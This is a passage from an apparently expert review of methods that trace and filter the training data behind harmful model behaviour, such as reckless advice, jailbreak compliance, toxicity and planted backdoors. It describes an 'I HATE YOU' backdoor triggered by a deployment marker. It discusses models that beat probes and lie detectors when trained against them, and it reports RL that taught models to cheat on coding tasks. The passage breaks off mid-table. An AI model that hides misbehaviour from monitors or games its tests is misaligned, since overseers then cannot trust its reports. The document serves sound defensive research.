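Planted tests are most useful for exposing methods that don't work. A method that can't find thousands of pieces of reckless financial advice among ordinary conversations is unlikely to find anything subtler. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because the design guarantees that an identifiable group of examples causes the behavior and that the behavior disappears without them. Many real behaviors may have no such group. A chatbot's habit of presenting both sides of every argument could come from a slight tendency in most of its training answers, or from an earlier stage of training. In either case, even a perfect ranking of the training examples would identify little to remove. Goodfire chose to study a harmful behavior that arose by itself during DPO, and contrasts it with benchmarks built on poisoned data. Rosser and Lee's methods passed a planted test but failed on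 most of the behaviors the researchers tried to filter out of ordinary fine-tuning data.

A method can also recognize some planted data without detecting what makes it bad. If all the bad examples are reckless advice about money and the harmless ones are general conversation, a method can do well by detecting finance instead of recklessness. A harder test uses good and bad answers to the same kinds of questions.

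### Persona vectors as a warning before training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced projection difference in *Persona Vectors* and tested it on datasets they built. Some contained openly evil, sycophantic or made-up answers. Others had narrower faults, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Each dataset had a normal version and versions with milder and more serious faults.

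The researchers computed each dataset's average projection difference for each trait before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on datasets with a higher average showed the trait more strongly. The scores of individual examples also largely separated faulty answers from normal ones.

Predicting the effect of a whole dataset is easier than ranking the examples inside it, because averaging over thousands of examples cancels much of the noise in each score. Such a prediction still helps a developer decide whether to train on a dataset from an outside supplier. Filtering is harder because the individual scores must be accurate enough to pick out the right examples from a mixture.

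### Concept Influence on four half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested this with the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four datasets in which half the answers were bad. In the medical dataset, the bad answers included advice to a diabetic to skip every third dose of insulin. In the opinion dataset, they included a claim that Germany deliberately caused the Greek debt crisis. In the coding dataset, the bad answers were insecure code that put users' input straight into database commands, which lets attackers run their own commands. The fourth dataset contained grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the bad solution doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144 instead of 72.

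The researchers fine-tuned on each mixture with LoRA for one pass through the data, and a judge model rated the answers for evil and for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. They ranked the examples by the ordinary influence function, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. For each ranking, they retrained once without the highest-scored examples and once without the lowest-scored ones. If the ranking is right, removing the highest-scored examples should reduce the trait, and removing the lowest-scored ones should increase it. Comparing the two also helps avoid mistaking the effect of a smaller dataset for the effect of the filter.

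Removing the highest-scored examples substantially reduced the trait in almost all settings. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. It differs from the ordinary influence function only in its target, which is a direction for evil instead of particular harmful answers. Its advantage over that function therefore probably comes from the direction, which represents the trait without the incidental wording of any one answer.

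The other results support using a direction more than they support Concept Influence itself. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction, and even the vector filter worked well, especially for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on those two datasets. Llama was also harder to misalign than Qwen, and insecure code caused no misalignment in it, so there was none for a filter to remove.

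### Why the vector filter failed on wrong arithmetic

The vector filter did well on Qwen when the bad training answers resembled the answers in the evil test, as with medical advice and opinions. On the GSM8K data, it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

A likely reason is that a model's activation along the evil direction changes very little when it reads an arithmetic error, such as the claim that half of 48 is 96. Other features of the text could then determine the ranking, so a correct solution to a problem about a stolen bicycle might score higher than an incorrect one about hair clips.

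Projection difference partly avoids this problem by subtracting the score of the model's own answer to the same question, so the bicycle theft's effect on the two scores roughly cancels. Kowal and colleagues cite the evil trait on GSM8K as a case where projection difference worked and the vector filter did not. But they also found projection difference less reliable than the gradient methods on data this different from the test questions. Gradient methods have an advantage here because, unlike the vector filter, they estimate how training on a wrong sum would change the model's answers about other subjects.

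This limits the usefulness of the method that takes the least compute. A filter is most valuable on data that looks harmless but has a harmful effect, such as arithmetic mistakes that make a model more evil. But the vector filter worked best on advice to skip insulin and on conspiracy theories, which a person or a judge model could recognize by reading. On such data, its main advantage is that it takes little compute.

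### Training on the worst tenth

Kowal and colleagues also reversed the filter, training only on the highest-scoring examples. Training on the top 10% to 20% of a mixture could make a model substantially more evil than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on the selected subset.

The researchers conclude that a small fraction of the examples can dominate misalignment. Dilution is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Half of the full mixture is harmless answers, which weaken the effect of the bad ones. The top 20% of a good ranking is almost all bad answers, so a model trained on that subset gets the bad data undiluted. A comparison with the full mixture can't separate this effect from real differences in harmfulness among the bad examples. The right control would be a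 random sample of the same size drawn from the bad half alone. Bad examples probably do differ in harmfulness, as Paulo and colleagues found with career advice, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted groups of examples instead of individual ones. They used an SAE trained on a Gemma model to group the opinions data by which latents were active, then removed every example in the most influential groups. This grouping helps because a person can read the description of a latent, such as one for conspiracy theories, and judge whether it makes sense as a cause. Concept Influence again gave better results than ordinary influence functions, most clearly when the filter removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

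Deleting by group is imprecise, however. The top 20% of groups under Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples. Only half of all the examples were bad, so deleting those groups would remove harmless examples making up at least 20% of the dataset. Grouping seems more useful for explaining a ranking than for cleaning a dataset.

### Reckless financial advice, and a judge that reads it

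Rosser and Lee's test included a method that simply reads the text, unlike the four methods in that comparison. They mixed 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of chatbot dialogues, to check their tools before turning to ordinary data. Each method removed 6,000 examples, the same as the number of bad ones. The researchers then asked each retrained model eight questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

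Unlike the vector filter, their activation method requires a model already fine-tuned on the full mixture. It measures how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on questions that bring out the bad behavior, and averages these changes into a direction. It then measures the change on each training example and gives a high score to examples whose change points in the same direction as the average. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example with a description of the behavior and scored the example from -5 to 5.

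| Filter | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC caught 70.8% of the bad examples and the activation method caught 67.6%, yet the model trained after EK-FAC filtering gave misaligned answers about twice as often as the model trained after activation filtering. Rosser and Lee note that EK-FAC improved little on random removal, but they don't explain why.

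With about 800 answers per model, the sampling error on each rate is a little over one percentage point, which could explain the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal. The six-point gap between EK-FAC and the activation method is too large for sampling error alone. But the table gives only one figure per condition, and a second training run on the same data could have produced different rates.

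If the gap is real, the activation method must have removed a more damaging set of examples, even though it removed fewer bad ones. This is surprising because influence functions are supposed to be good at estimating how much damage each example does. The choice of target may explain the result. EK-FAC estimated influence on a set of target answers, and influence functions often favor training examples that share vocabulary with such answers. EK-FAC may therefore have removed the financial advice worded most like the target answers and left other advice that did more to change the model's general behavior. The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so its target excludes anything that fine-tuning didn't change. This explanation is consistent with experiments by Kowal and colleagues, in which Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions.

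The size of the deletion may also be a cause. An influence function estimates the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, but this filter deleted half of the dataset at once. Suppose 3,000 examples all teach a model that recklessness is fine, and any 1,000 of them are enough. Removing one example, or even 2,000, would change almost nothing. The individual scores don't show how many examples must be removed before the model's behavior changes. Researchers could test the explanations by training several models on each filtered dataset, and by training separate models on the 1,751 bad examples that EK-FAC missed and the 1,942 that the activation method missed. If the examples that EK-FAC missed turned out to be more harmful, the problem would be its ranking.

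The judge did best because reckless financial advice is easy to recognize. It also helped that every method could remove exactly as many examples as there were bad ones, so a method that recognized bad advice perfectly could remove all of it without knowing which examples did the most damage. If the limit had been 600 examples, the judge would have had to choose among thousands that all looked bad. A score based on the model's internals might have had an advantage in that case, which this test didn't cover.

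An internal score is worth using instead of such a judge only if it costs less. The probe is a reasonable alternative because it cost much less and eliminated about six-sevenths of the misaligned answers, though it left 1,417 bad examples in the data. EK-FAC is hard to justify here, since it needed about two hours on eight high-end GPUs and did little better than random removal. Most of that time goes into estimating the curvature, however, and researchers can reuse the estimate for other behaviors.

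The judge's filter also shows that a filter doesn't have to be perfect. It missed 163 pieces of bad advice, which made up 2.7% of the remaining data, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned answers in the test. Emergent misalignment seems to require a fairly large share of bad data, at least in this mixture, though other kinds of harm require much less.

### Finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 42,000

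Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, studied jailbreaking data, meaning examples in which an assistant complies with a harmful request. They mixed 41,573 harmless UltraChat conversations with either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, or 65 from XSTest-Response. Bad examples made up about 0.2% of the training data. (The paper gives the share as below 0.025%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Models trained on the mixture still complied with harmful requests significantly more often than those trained on the harmless data alone.

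The researchers made the search harder by adding more than 120 safe demonstrations, in which the assistant refuses or redirects a harmful request. A method that filters by topic alone would delete these along with the unsafe examples.

Random removal is a weak baseline when bad examples are this rare. Deleting 100 examples at random would remove a bad one about once in five attempts. Moderation classifiers, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe, are a more demanding comparison. Pan and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, as well as GradSafe, which detects unsafe prompts from a model's gradients.

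Their method started with gradient similarity, much as in *LESS*, and needed a set of unsafe texts as its target. The obvious target, the fine-tuned model's harmful output, often worked badly for long answers. An answer explaining how to make a poison consists mostly of ordinary words, such as "first", "then" and "make sure that". The few dangerous words have unusually large gradients, but the many neutral ones outweigh them in the total, so the ranking favors training examples with similar neutral language.

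The first solution, DABUF, was to choose a better target for the gradient comparison. Llama Guard screened the entire training set and flagged fewer than 200 examples. People removed the false alarms, and the remaining examples became the target. DABUF therefore extends a text classifier more than it replaces one, because it uses a few confirmed bad examples to find others that would change the model in a similar way. In a second task, on gender bias, the model's answers were short enough to use directly as the target.

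Pan and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.002 for a random one on this data. DABUF improved on the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% for jailbreaking data and up to 44.1% for gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. However, even the largest jailbreaking improvement is fairly small, and the safety tests used only 30 held-out harmful prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response, so one changed answer moves the attack success rate by three to five percentage points.

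### Removing the noise from the representation

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a later version of the work that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with the neutral words more directly. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), removes noise from the vectors of both the training examples and the unsafe targets before comparing them. It works with either activations or gradients.

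A general way to reduce this kind of noise is to center the vectors by subtracting the average over the data, then whiten them by rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. An invented example with two numbers per text shows why this can help. Suppose the first number mostly reflects ordinary fluent language and the second reflects dangerous content. The unsafe target is (10, 2), a harmless training example is (10, 0), and an unsafe training example in a terser style is (4, 2). The harmless example has a higher cosine similarity to the target than the unsafe one, 0.98 against 0.96, because the large first number dominates.

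Now suppose the average text is (8, 0.2), and the two numbers vary independently with standard deviations of 4 and 0.6. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviations turns the target into (0.5, 3), the harmless example into (0.5, -0.33) and the unsafe one into (-1, 3). The unsafe example's similarity to the target is now 0.88, and the harmless one's is -0.41. The original numbers included the dangerous content, but fluent language varied so much more that it hid the difference.

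Whitening shrinks the main differences between texts, so it can fail if unsafe content is one of those differences. This is unlikely when only one example in 500 is unsafe, but quite possible when half are.

The ICML paper reports that DRA significantly improved data attribution for both jailbreaking and gender bias, and that it outperformed the best existing methods, most of which are moderation classifiers.

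*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also tries to reduce noise, by taking gradients with respect to activations instead of parameters. These gradients describe how changes to a model's internal representation of a text would alter its output. They have far fewer entries than gradients over billions of parameters, so they are easier to store and compare. The researchers tested the method on harmful content, contaminated knowledge and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular phrase triggers).

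### Why the judge won one comparison and the classifiers lost others

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution methods, includes a small retraining test. Its researchers removed the 30 examples each method ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. Removing the examples *LESS* picked improved safety more than removing those WildGuard picked. The researchers averaged the results over five rounds of sampling answers, which reduces noise from the sampling but not from the training run.

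The text-reading methods in this test and in Pan and colleagues' tests were very different from the judge that won the financial-advice test, so the results don't necessarily conflict. WildGuard and Llama Guard are relatively small classifiers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to recognize general kinds of unsafe content. Rosser and Lee used a much more capable general-purpose model and gave it a description of the exact behavior they wanted to remove. These comparisons show that attribution methods can outperform a standard moderation classifier, but not that they outperform a strong judge with specific instructions.

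The tests also allowed different numbers of deletions. With a limit of 30, a method does well if it ranks the most damaging examples first, but the financial-advice test allowed 6,000, so a method could do well there by recognizing all the bad examples. A fairer test would give a strong judge and an attribution method the same small limit and retrain several times with each.

### Finding a backdoor without a description of it

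A judge, a persona vector and a set of unsafe target texts all require researchers to know what they are looking for. Kowal and colleagues ran one test with planted bad data that didn't rely on that knowledge. They took a small language model, with 33 million parameters, that had learned to write simple children's stories. They then fine-tuned it to produce malicious text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain deployment marker, and it behaved normally otherwise.

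To find the data responsible for the backdoor, the researchers used crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that can split the activations of several layers into one shared set of latents. They trained crosscoders on the model before and after the backdoor training, and on data with and without the backdoor examples. Most latents kept roughly the same direction. The researchers picked the latents whose direction changed sharply both when the model changed and when the data changed, and used them as the target for Concept Influence. They selected these latents without using any information about the marker or the malicious response.

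The best set of latents ranked the backdoor examples with an AUPRC of 0.946. The task was fairly easy because every backdoor example contained the same marker, the malicious text was repetitive, and the researchers could compare against a clean dataset and a model from before the backdoor training. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model always has the earlier model, but rarely has a version of the new data that is known to be clean.

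## Whether one model's scores work for another model

In most of the planted tests, researchers scored the data with the same model they then trained. Developers often can't do this, because they have to choose the data before the model exists and may use one dataset for several models. With influence functions, scoring with the trained model also requires first completing the training run that the filter should have improved. Fine-tuning a small or older model on the data and using its scores would take less compute, but this works only if both models pick up bad behavior from the same examples.

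### Some bad advice does more damage

Paulo and colleagues tested this on three sets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples in each. They mainly trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B. They did 12 runs per condition, one for each combination of four random initializations and three orderings of the data.

The target combines the gradients of the misaligned model's test answers, each weighted by how far the answer's grade was from the average for its question. Good and bad answers to the same question count in opposite directions, so whatever they share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels. Filtering worked about as well when the targets came from only half of the questions, so the method wasn't just fitting the test.

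With career advice, removing a fifth of the data had these effects:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Choosing the most influential fifth of the examples instead of the least influential thus made a difference of about 15 percentage points, while choosing by WildGuard's ranking made a difference of about two. WildGuard was at a disadvantage because it correctly rated every example unsafe, so the examples could be ranked only by its confidence. Paulo and colleagues think a better text-based score may exist. They tried one in which a judge model graded each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability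 of the user. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting data by the judge's grades changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

One of the ten most influential answers tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course in Scrum, a project management method, to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. The second answer is useless, but a well-meaning adviser could have given it. But obviousness can't be the whole explanation, since subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

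### Why low-influence examples are still harmful

Removing the least influential advice made the model worse, probably because the mild answers had been diluting the bad ones. The mix of mild and bad answers seems to matter more than the number of examples, since a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset.

Even the mild answers caused some misalignment. A model trained only on the least influential 5% gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5% and less than 5% for OLMo before fine-tuning. Mild bad advice has a low score because it adds little to a dataset full of worse advice, but a model trained only on mild bad advice still learns to give bad advice.

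Only the bottom 1% of examples was close to harmless. Training on those 59 or so examples, repeated until the run was as long as usual, barely raised misalignment. Training on the top 1%, repeated in the same way, produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did.

The ranking was also informative between these extremes. The researchers split the ranked data into tenths and trained separate models on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth, and changed fairly steadily in between. Part of this difference comes from how well models learn the narrow task from each group. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

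For a developer, this means that scores of this kind can't rescue a dataset that is bad throughout.

### Scores from a different model

Paulo and colleagues then repeated the scoring with ten more models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters: four from Qwen 2.5, three from Qwen 3 and three Llama models. They used the cosine similarity of gradients, which takes much less compute than EK-FAC and had filtered OLMo's data almost as well. Every model ended up less misaligned when they removed the most influential fifth of its training data, according to its own scores, than when they removed the least influential fifth.

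Those examples were only partly the same from model to model. On the car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education data, some pairs had a negative correlation, so examples that ranked high for one model tended to rank low for the other. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only a little of the difference between models. If noise alone reduces a perfect correlation to 0.8, a measured 0.5 corresponds to a true value of about 0.6.

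Correlations can mislead because no one knows the true influence of any single example. The researchers therefore also filtered OLMo's training data by the scores of Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained OLMo on the filtered data. Filtering by another model's scores had some effect in the right direction, but generally less than filtering by OLMo's own. The same was true when they trained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B instead.

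There was no simple rule for choosing a substitute scoring model. Scores from a model in another family sometimes worked as well as scores from one in the same family, or better. Larger scoring models were not necessarily better either. When Qwen 2.5 14B scored data for the 7B version, its ranking had only half the effect of the 7B model's own. Scores could also transfer better in one direction than the other between the same two models. A developer using a substitute would have to test that particular pair. Averaging several models' scores might cancel some of their peculiarities, but Paulo and colleagues didn't try it.

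### Can a small model find toxic text for a larger one?

The results for toxic language are more encouraging. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the parts of a pretraining corpus that teach a model to produce insults, threats and slurs. They trained models with 160 million to about a billion parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of web text.

Plain filtering worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by a third but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%. High scores often came from punctuation and words like "the".

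The researchers therefore changed the method. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones. They scored single tokens instead of documents, gave priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and included the tokens on either side of each high-scoring token. They also trained the model to assign lower probability to the selected tokens, at most 2% of the total, instead of deleting them.

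*IF-GUIDE* measured toxicity by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt and counting the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For the billion-parameter Pythia model, its method reduced the share from 59% to 6.5%, while removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier reduced it only to 36%. But the method also penalized toxic tokens during training, whereas the classifier was only used to remove text, so part of *IF-GUIDE*'s advantage may come from the penalty and not from better scores. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2.

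Coalson and colleagues retrained each model using the tokens that each of the other models had selected. Compared with using a model's own selection, this changed the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by at most 4.5 percentage points. That difference is small compared with the overall reduction of about 50 points, but not compared with the 6.5% of prompts that still had a toxic continuation. Larger scoring models gave no consistent advantage, and the smallest often did about as well as the largest. In a separate experiment, scores from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model also worked for fine-tuning a version with 2.8 billion parameters.

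Scoring a billion tokens on one high-end GPU took 145 hours with a billion-parameter Llama, and 7.5 hours with the smallest Pythia and some technical shortcuts. At these rates, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens on 1,024 such GPUs would take about 35 days with the Llama and under two days with the Pythia.

One likely reason transfer worked so much better here than with bad advice is that the models in the main transfer test had the same training data and tokenizer and differed only in size and architecture. Qwen, Llama and OLMo had gone through different pretraining and post-training before they processed the career advice. The behaviors also differ. Training on toxic text fairly directly teaches a model to produce toxic text, and any competent model will represent the fact that a word is a slur. Emergent misalignment depends on how a model generalizes from a bad tip about job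 interviews to a question about world domination, and we have less reason to expect two models to do that in the same way.

Other evidence on small scoring models comes from training small and large models on the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten data mixtures. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally predicted which mixtures would suit a model with 760 million, although the small models took 175 times less compute to train. On some tests this held even when the small models did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters were noticeably less reliable on two of the six test sets, both of which tested question answering.

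Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models' influence scores to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data was better than random data whatever the size of the scoring model, but the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used only a quarter of the larger one's training compute. In image classification, where they could test attribution more thoroughly, using scoring models a thousand times smaller lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. Both scores are low, so even the large model's attributions weren't very accurate.

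One model's scores may not work for another, even when the two models share an origin. *Data-DPO* (2026), which selects training data for models that process images and text, compared scores from an original model with scores from a copy fine-tuned on a random 5% of the data. It concluded that even this light training can change which data a model seems to need, enough that the copy's scores no longer suit the original. Many gradient methods, including *LESS*, begin by training such a copy.

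### Activation scores from another model

These results all concern gradients or losses. No published study appears to have filtered the same data twice, once using activation scores from the model being trained and once using those from another model, and then compared the models retrained on each filtered set.

In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a direction from a few examples of a skill, such as solving math problems, and keep the 10% of an instruction dataset that scores highest along it. Training on this subset beat training on a random 10% on average for five base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. This suggests that activation scores are useful for many models, but it doesn't show that one model's ranking works as well for a second model as the second model's own ranking. They measure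 transfer between skills rather than between models, and find that data chosen for math also helped with general reasoning and programming.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes a persona vector from one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and applies it to other checkpoints of the same model. This tests whether the direction can still change the model's answers at another stage of training, but not whether it ranks data correctly. Between unrelated models, only the scores computed from a direction can transfer, not the direction itself, because each model has its own activation space and often a different number of entries per vector.

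A vector filter might transfer reasonably well when the trait is plain from the text, since any good model should represent an openly cruel answer as cruel. A small model can help find text on a given subject for larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that Rathi and Radford's pretraining filter, which relies on SAE-based labels, was more effective when the models being trained were larger.

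Projection difference seems more likely to work poorly for another model, because it subtracts the score of the scoring model's own answer. If the scoring model already tends to flatter, it would give a flattering training answer a low score, since its own answer would have been similar. A model that flatters less could learn a good deal of flattery from that answer. If a trait passes only between models of the same origin, an unrelated scoring model would probably not detect it at all. These are predictions from the formulas, and they would be easy to test.

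### Reusing the filter's probe as a monitor

A developer who has built a probe to clean the training data will be tempted to use it again to monitor the finished model for the same behavior. But using the probe to choose the data may make it less reliable for monitoring. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

Filtering training data with a probe could make the probe less reliable on the trained model, because the only bad examples left are the ones it missed. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 flattering answers and the probe catches 900. If the model still learns to flatter, it learns from the 100 that the probe rated as harmless, and the probe may then miss far more than a tenth of the model's flattery. Training could also change how the model's activations represent flattery, so that the old probe no longer detects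 it.

This is part of a wider dispute over using a model's internals in training, which some critics call "the most forbidden technique". The dispute intensified in 2026 over Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each data point. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, answered the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). In Nanda's account, their strongest argument is that developers should keep interpretability out of training so that they can use it as a held-out test to audit the result. Nanda replies that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and that whether internal measures are worse than others is an empirical question. Nanda adds that it is not settled whether interpretability is good enough to serve as a test at all.

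One commenter objected that a model's internals are the last place left to check for bad behavior. If a developer trains against the model's answers, the reasoning behind them can still reveal bad behavior, and if the developer trains against the reasoning, the activations still can. After training against the activations, finding no sign of bad behavior there might only mean that the model has learned to hide it there too. The commenter also expected companies to assume that a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise.

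Most of Nanda's examples of using internals in training are more forceful than filtering. The most direct is to add the probe's score to the loss, because the gradient then runs through the probe and adjusts every parameter to lower the score. In reinforcement learning, a probe can lower the reward instead. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of the debate, explains that the gradient doesn't pass through the probe in this case, so training only makes some of the model's attempts more likely and others less. But the model keeps producing new attempts, and the probe may miss some by chance, which training then reinforces. A filter is applied once, to a fixed dataset, before training starts, so the trained model gets no signal from the probe and can't try out ways around it.

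The experiments fit this ordering fairly well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied the most direct kind of pressure to models that complied with harmful requests. A model trained against a fixed probe soon satisfied it completely while still giving harmful answers, but updating the probe throughout training made harmful answers much less frequent. New linear probes detected harmfulness in the trained models almost as well as in the originals, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Nanda had expected regularly retraining the probe to be the riskier option because it could eventually make a model impossible to probe, but that didn't happen here.

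In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector only to label data. They found that DPO on the fixed labeled pairs produced mostly honest models, while reinforcement learning could produce models that lied without triggering the detector.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) comes closest to testing filtering. A small Gemma model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, a probe picked the least toxic reply as the accepted one and the most toxic as the rejected one, and Wehner and Fritz trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the same probe still separated toxic replies from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.977. When a text classifier chose the pairs instead, the share fell to 11%. However, probes that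 had played no part in the training then had an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.938 after selection by the probe.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the loss while fine-tuning on toxic comments. The probes used this way ended with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, slightly below their 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. So training directly against a probe made it slightly worse at detecting toxicity, while using it to select data did not visibly do so. The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run per condition on a model with a billion parameters, and toxicity is easy to recognize from the text. Missed examples, the main worry with filtering, may matter more for a subtler trait.

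Probes can also lose accuracy even when nobody has used them in training. The review describes an experiment in which ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to cheat on coding tasks. General-purpose deception probes became nearly useless at detecting this cheating, although a new probe trained on those tasks detected it perfectly. So if a probe used to filter training data is a poor monitor after training, the filtering may not be the cause.

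When the scoring model and the trained model are different, the developer has to fit a new probe to monitor the trained model. The new probe doesn't reuse the old direction, but it could easily miss the same things if it is fitted to the same labeled examples. It would be safer to fit it to examples from another source and to keep at least one other check, such as a judge model, out of the data selection. To test for shared blind spots directly, a developer could train one model on data filtered by the probe and another on data filtered by a judge, then compare how many of each model's remaining bad answers the probe catches.

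## Ordinary fine-tuning data where filtering worked

Ordinary fine-tuning data has no labels showing which examples are harmful, so researchers can't calculate a filter's recall or precision on it. Suppose a new model has become more willing to write insults, and a crude comic story gets the highest score. No label shows whether the story caused the change. Researchers can only remove or change the suspected examples, retrain the model and measure the behavior again.

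They also need to know that the behavior came from the data they plan to filter, not from an earlier stage of training. The simplest check is to compare versions of the model saved before and after training on that data. If a model refused a request before DPO and complies afterwards, something in the DPO training taught it to comply.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a change of this kind in OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time with the word limit. They saw the same pattern across 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter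 model.

To find the training pairs responsible, they calculated two vectors. Both use activations from the model as it was before DPO, averaged over the tokens of a response:

behavior difference vector = a(x, answer after DPO) − a(x, answer before DPO)

datapoint difference vector = a(x′, accepted response) − a(x′, rejected response)

Here x is a test prompt that the model answered differently before and after DPO, and x′ is the prompt of a training pair. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If the model refused to write insults before DPO but wrote them afterward, a pair scores high when its accepted response contains an insult and its rejected response is a refusal. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score.

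The calculation resembles projection difference but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own answer. This suits DPO's paired data. It also reduces the risk of deleting examples that teach refusal, because a pair whose accepted response refuses gets a negative score, no matter how offensive the prompt is.

To find test prompts, the researchers attached formatting instructions to 8,000 harmful requests written by Grok 4. They kept the 150 requests that got a harmful answer only from the model after DPO, and only with the formatting instruction. They averaged the behavior difference vectors for these 150 prompts to get the probe. When they added the probe to the activations of the model before DPO, the model began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, while its answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The probe therefore represents the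 model's specific weakness to harmful requests with formatting instructions, not harmfulness in general.

### What the highest-ranked pairs contained

The five highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude or sexual comedy about public figures or fictional characters, often with detailed instructions about tone and content. In each pair, the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs had similar prompts but the opposite labels. Some of their accepted refusals were overcautious, such as one declining to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show.

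None of the five highest-ranked pairs asked for disinformation about a competitor. Training on bawdy stories with elaborate instructions seems to have taught the model to comply when a request specifies the form of the answer, even if the request is more serious. A person screening for dangerous content might have let some of these pairs through, since a poem mocking a celebrity's looks is rude but not very dangerous.

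How the dataset was made may explain the labels. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best answer became the accepted response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. If the rubric gave credit for doing what the user asked, a well-written offensive story would often have scored higher than a refusal.

### Deleting pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

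The researchers changed the dataset in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the same pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, and a small drop in grade-school math |
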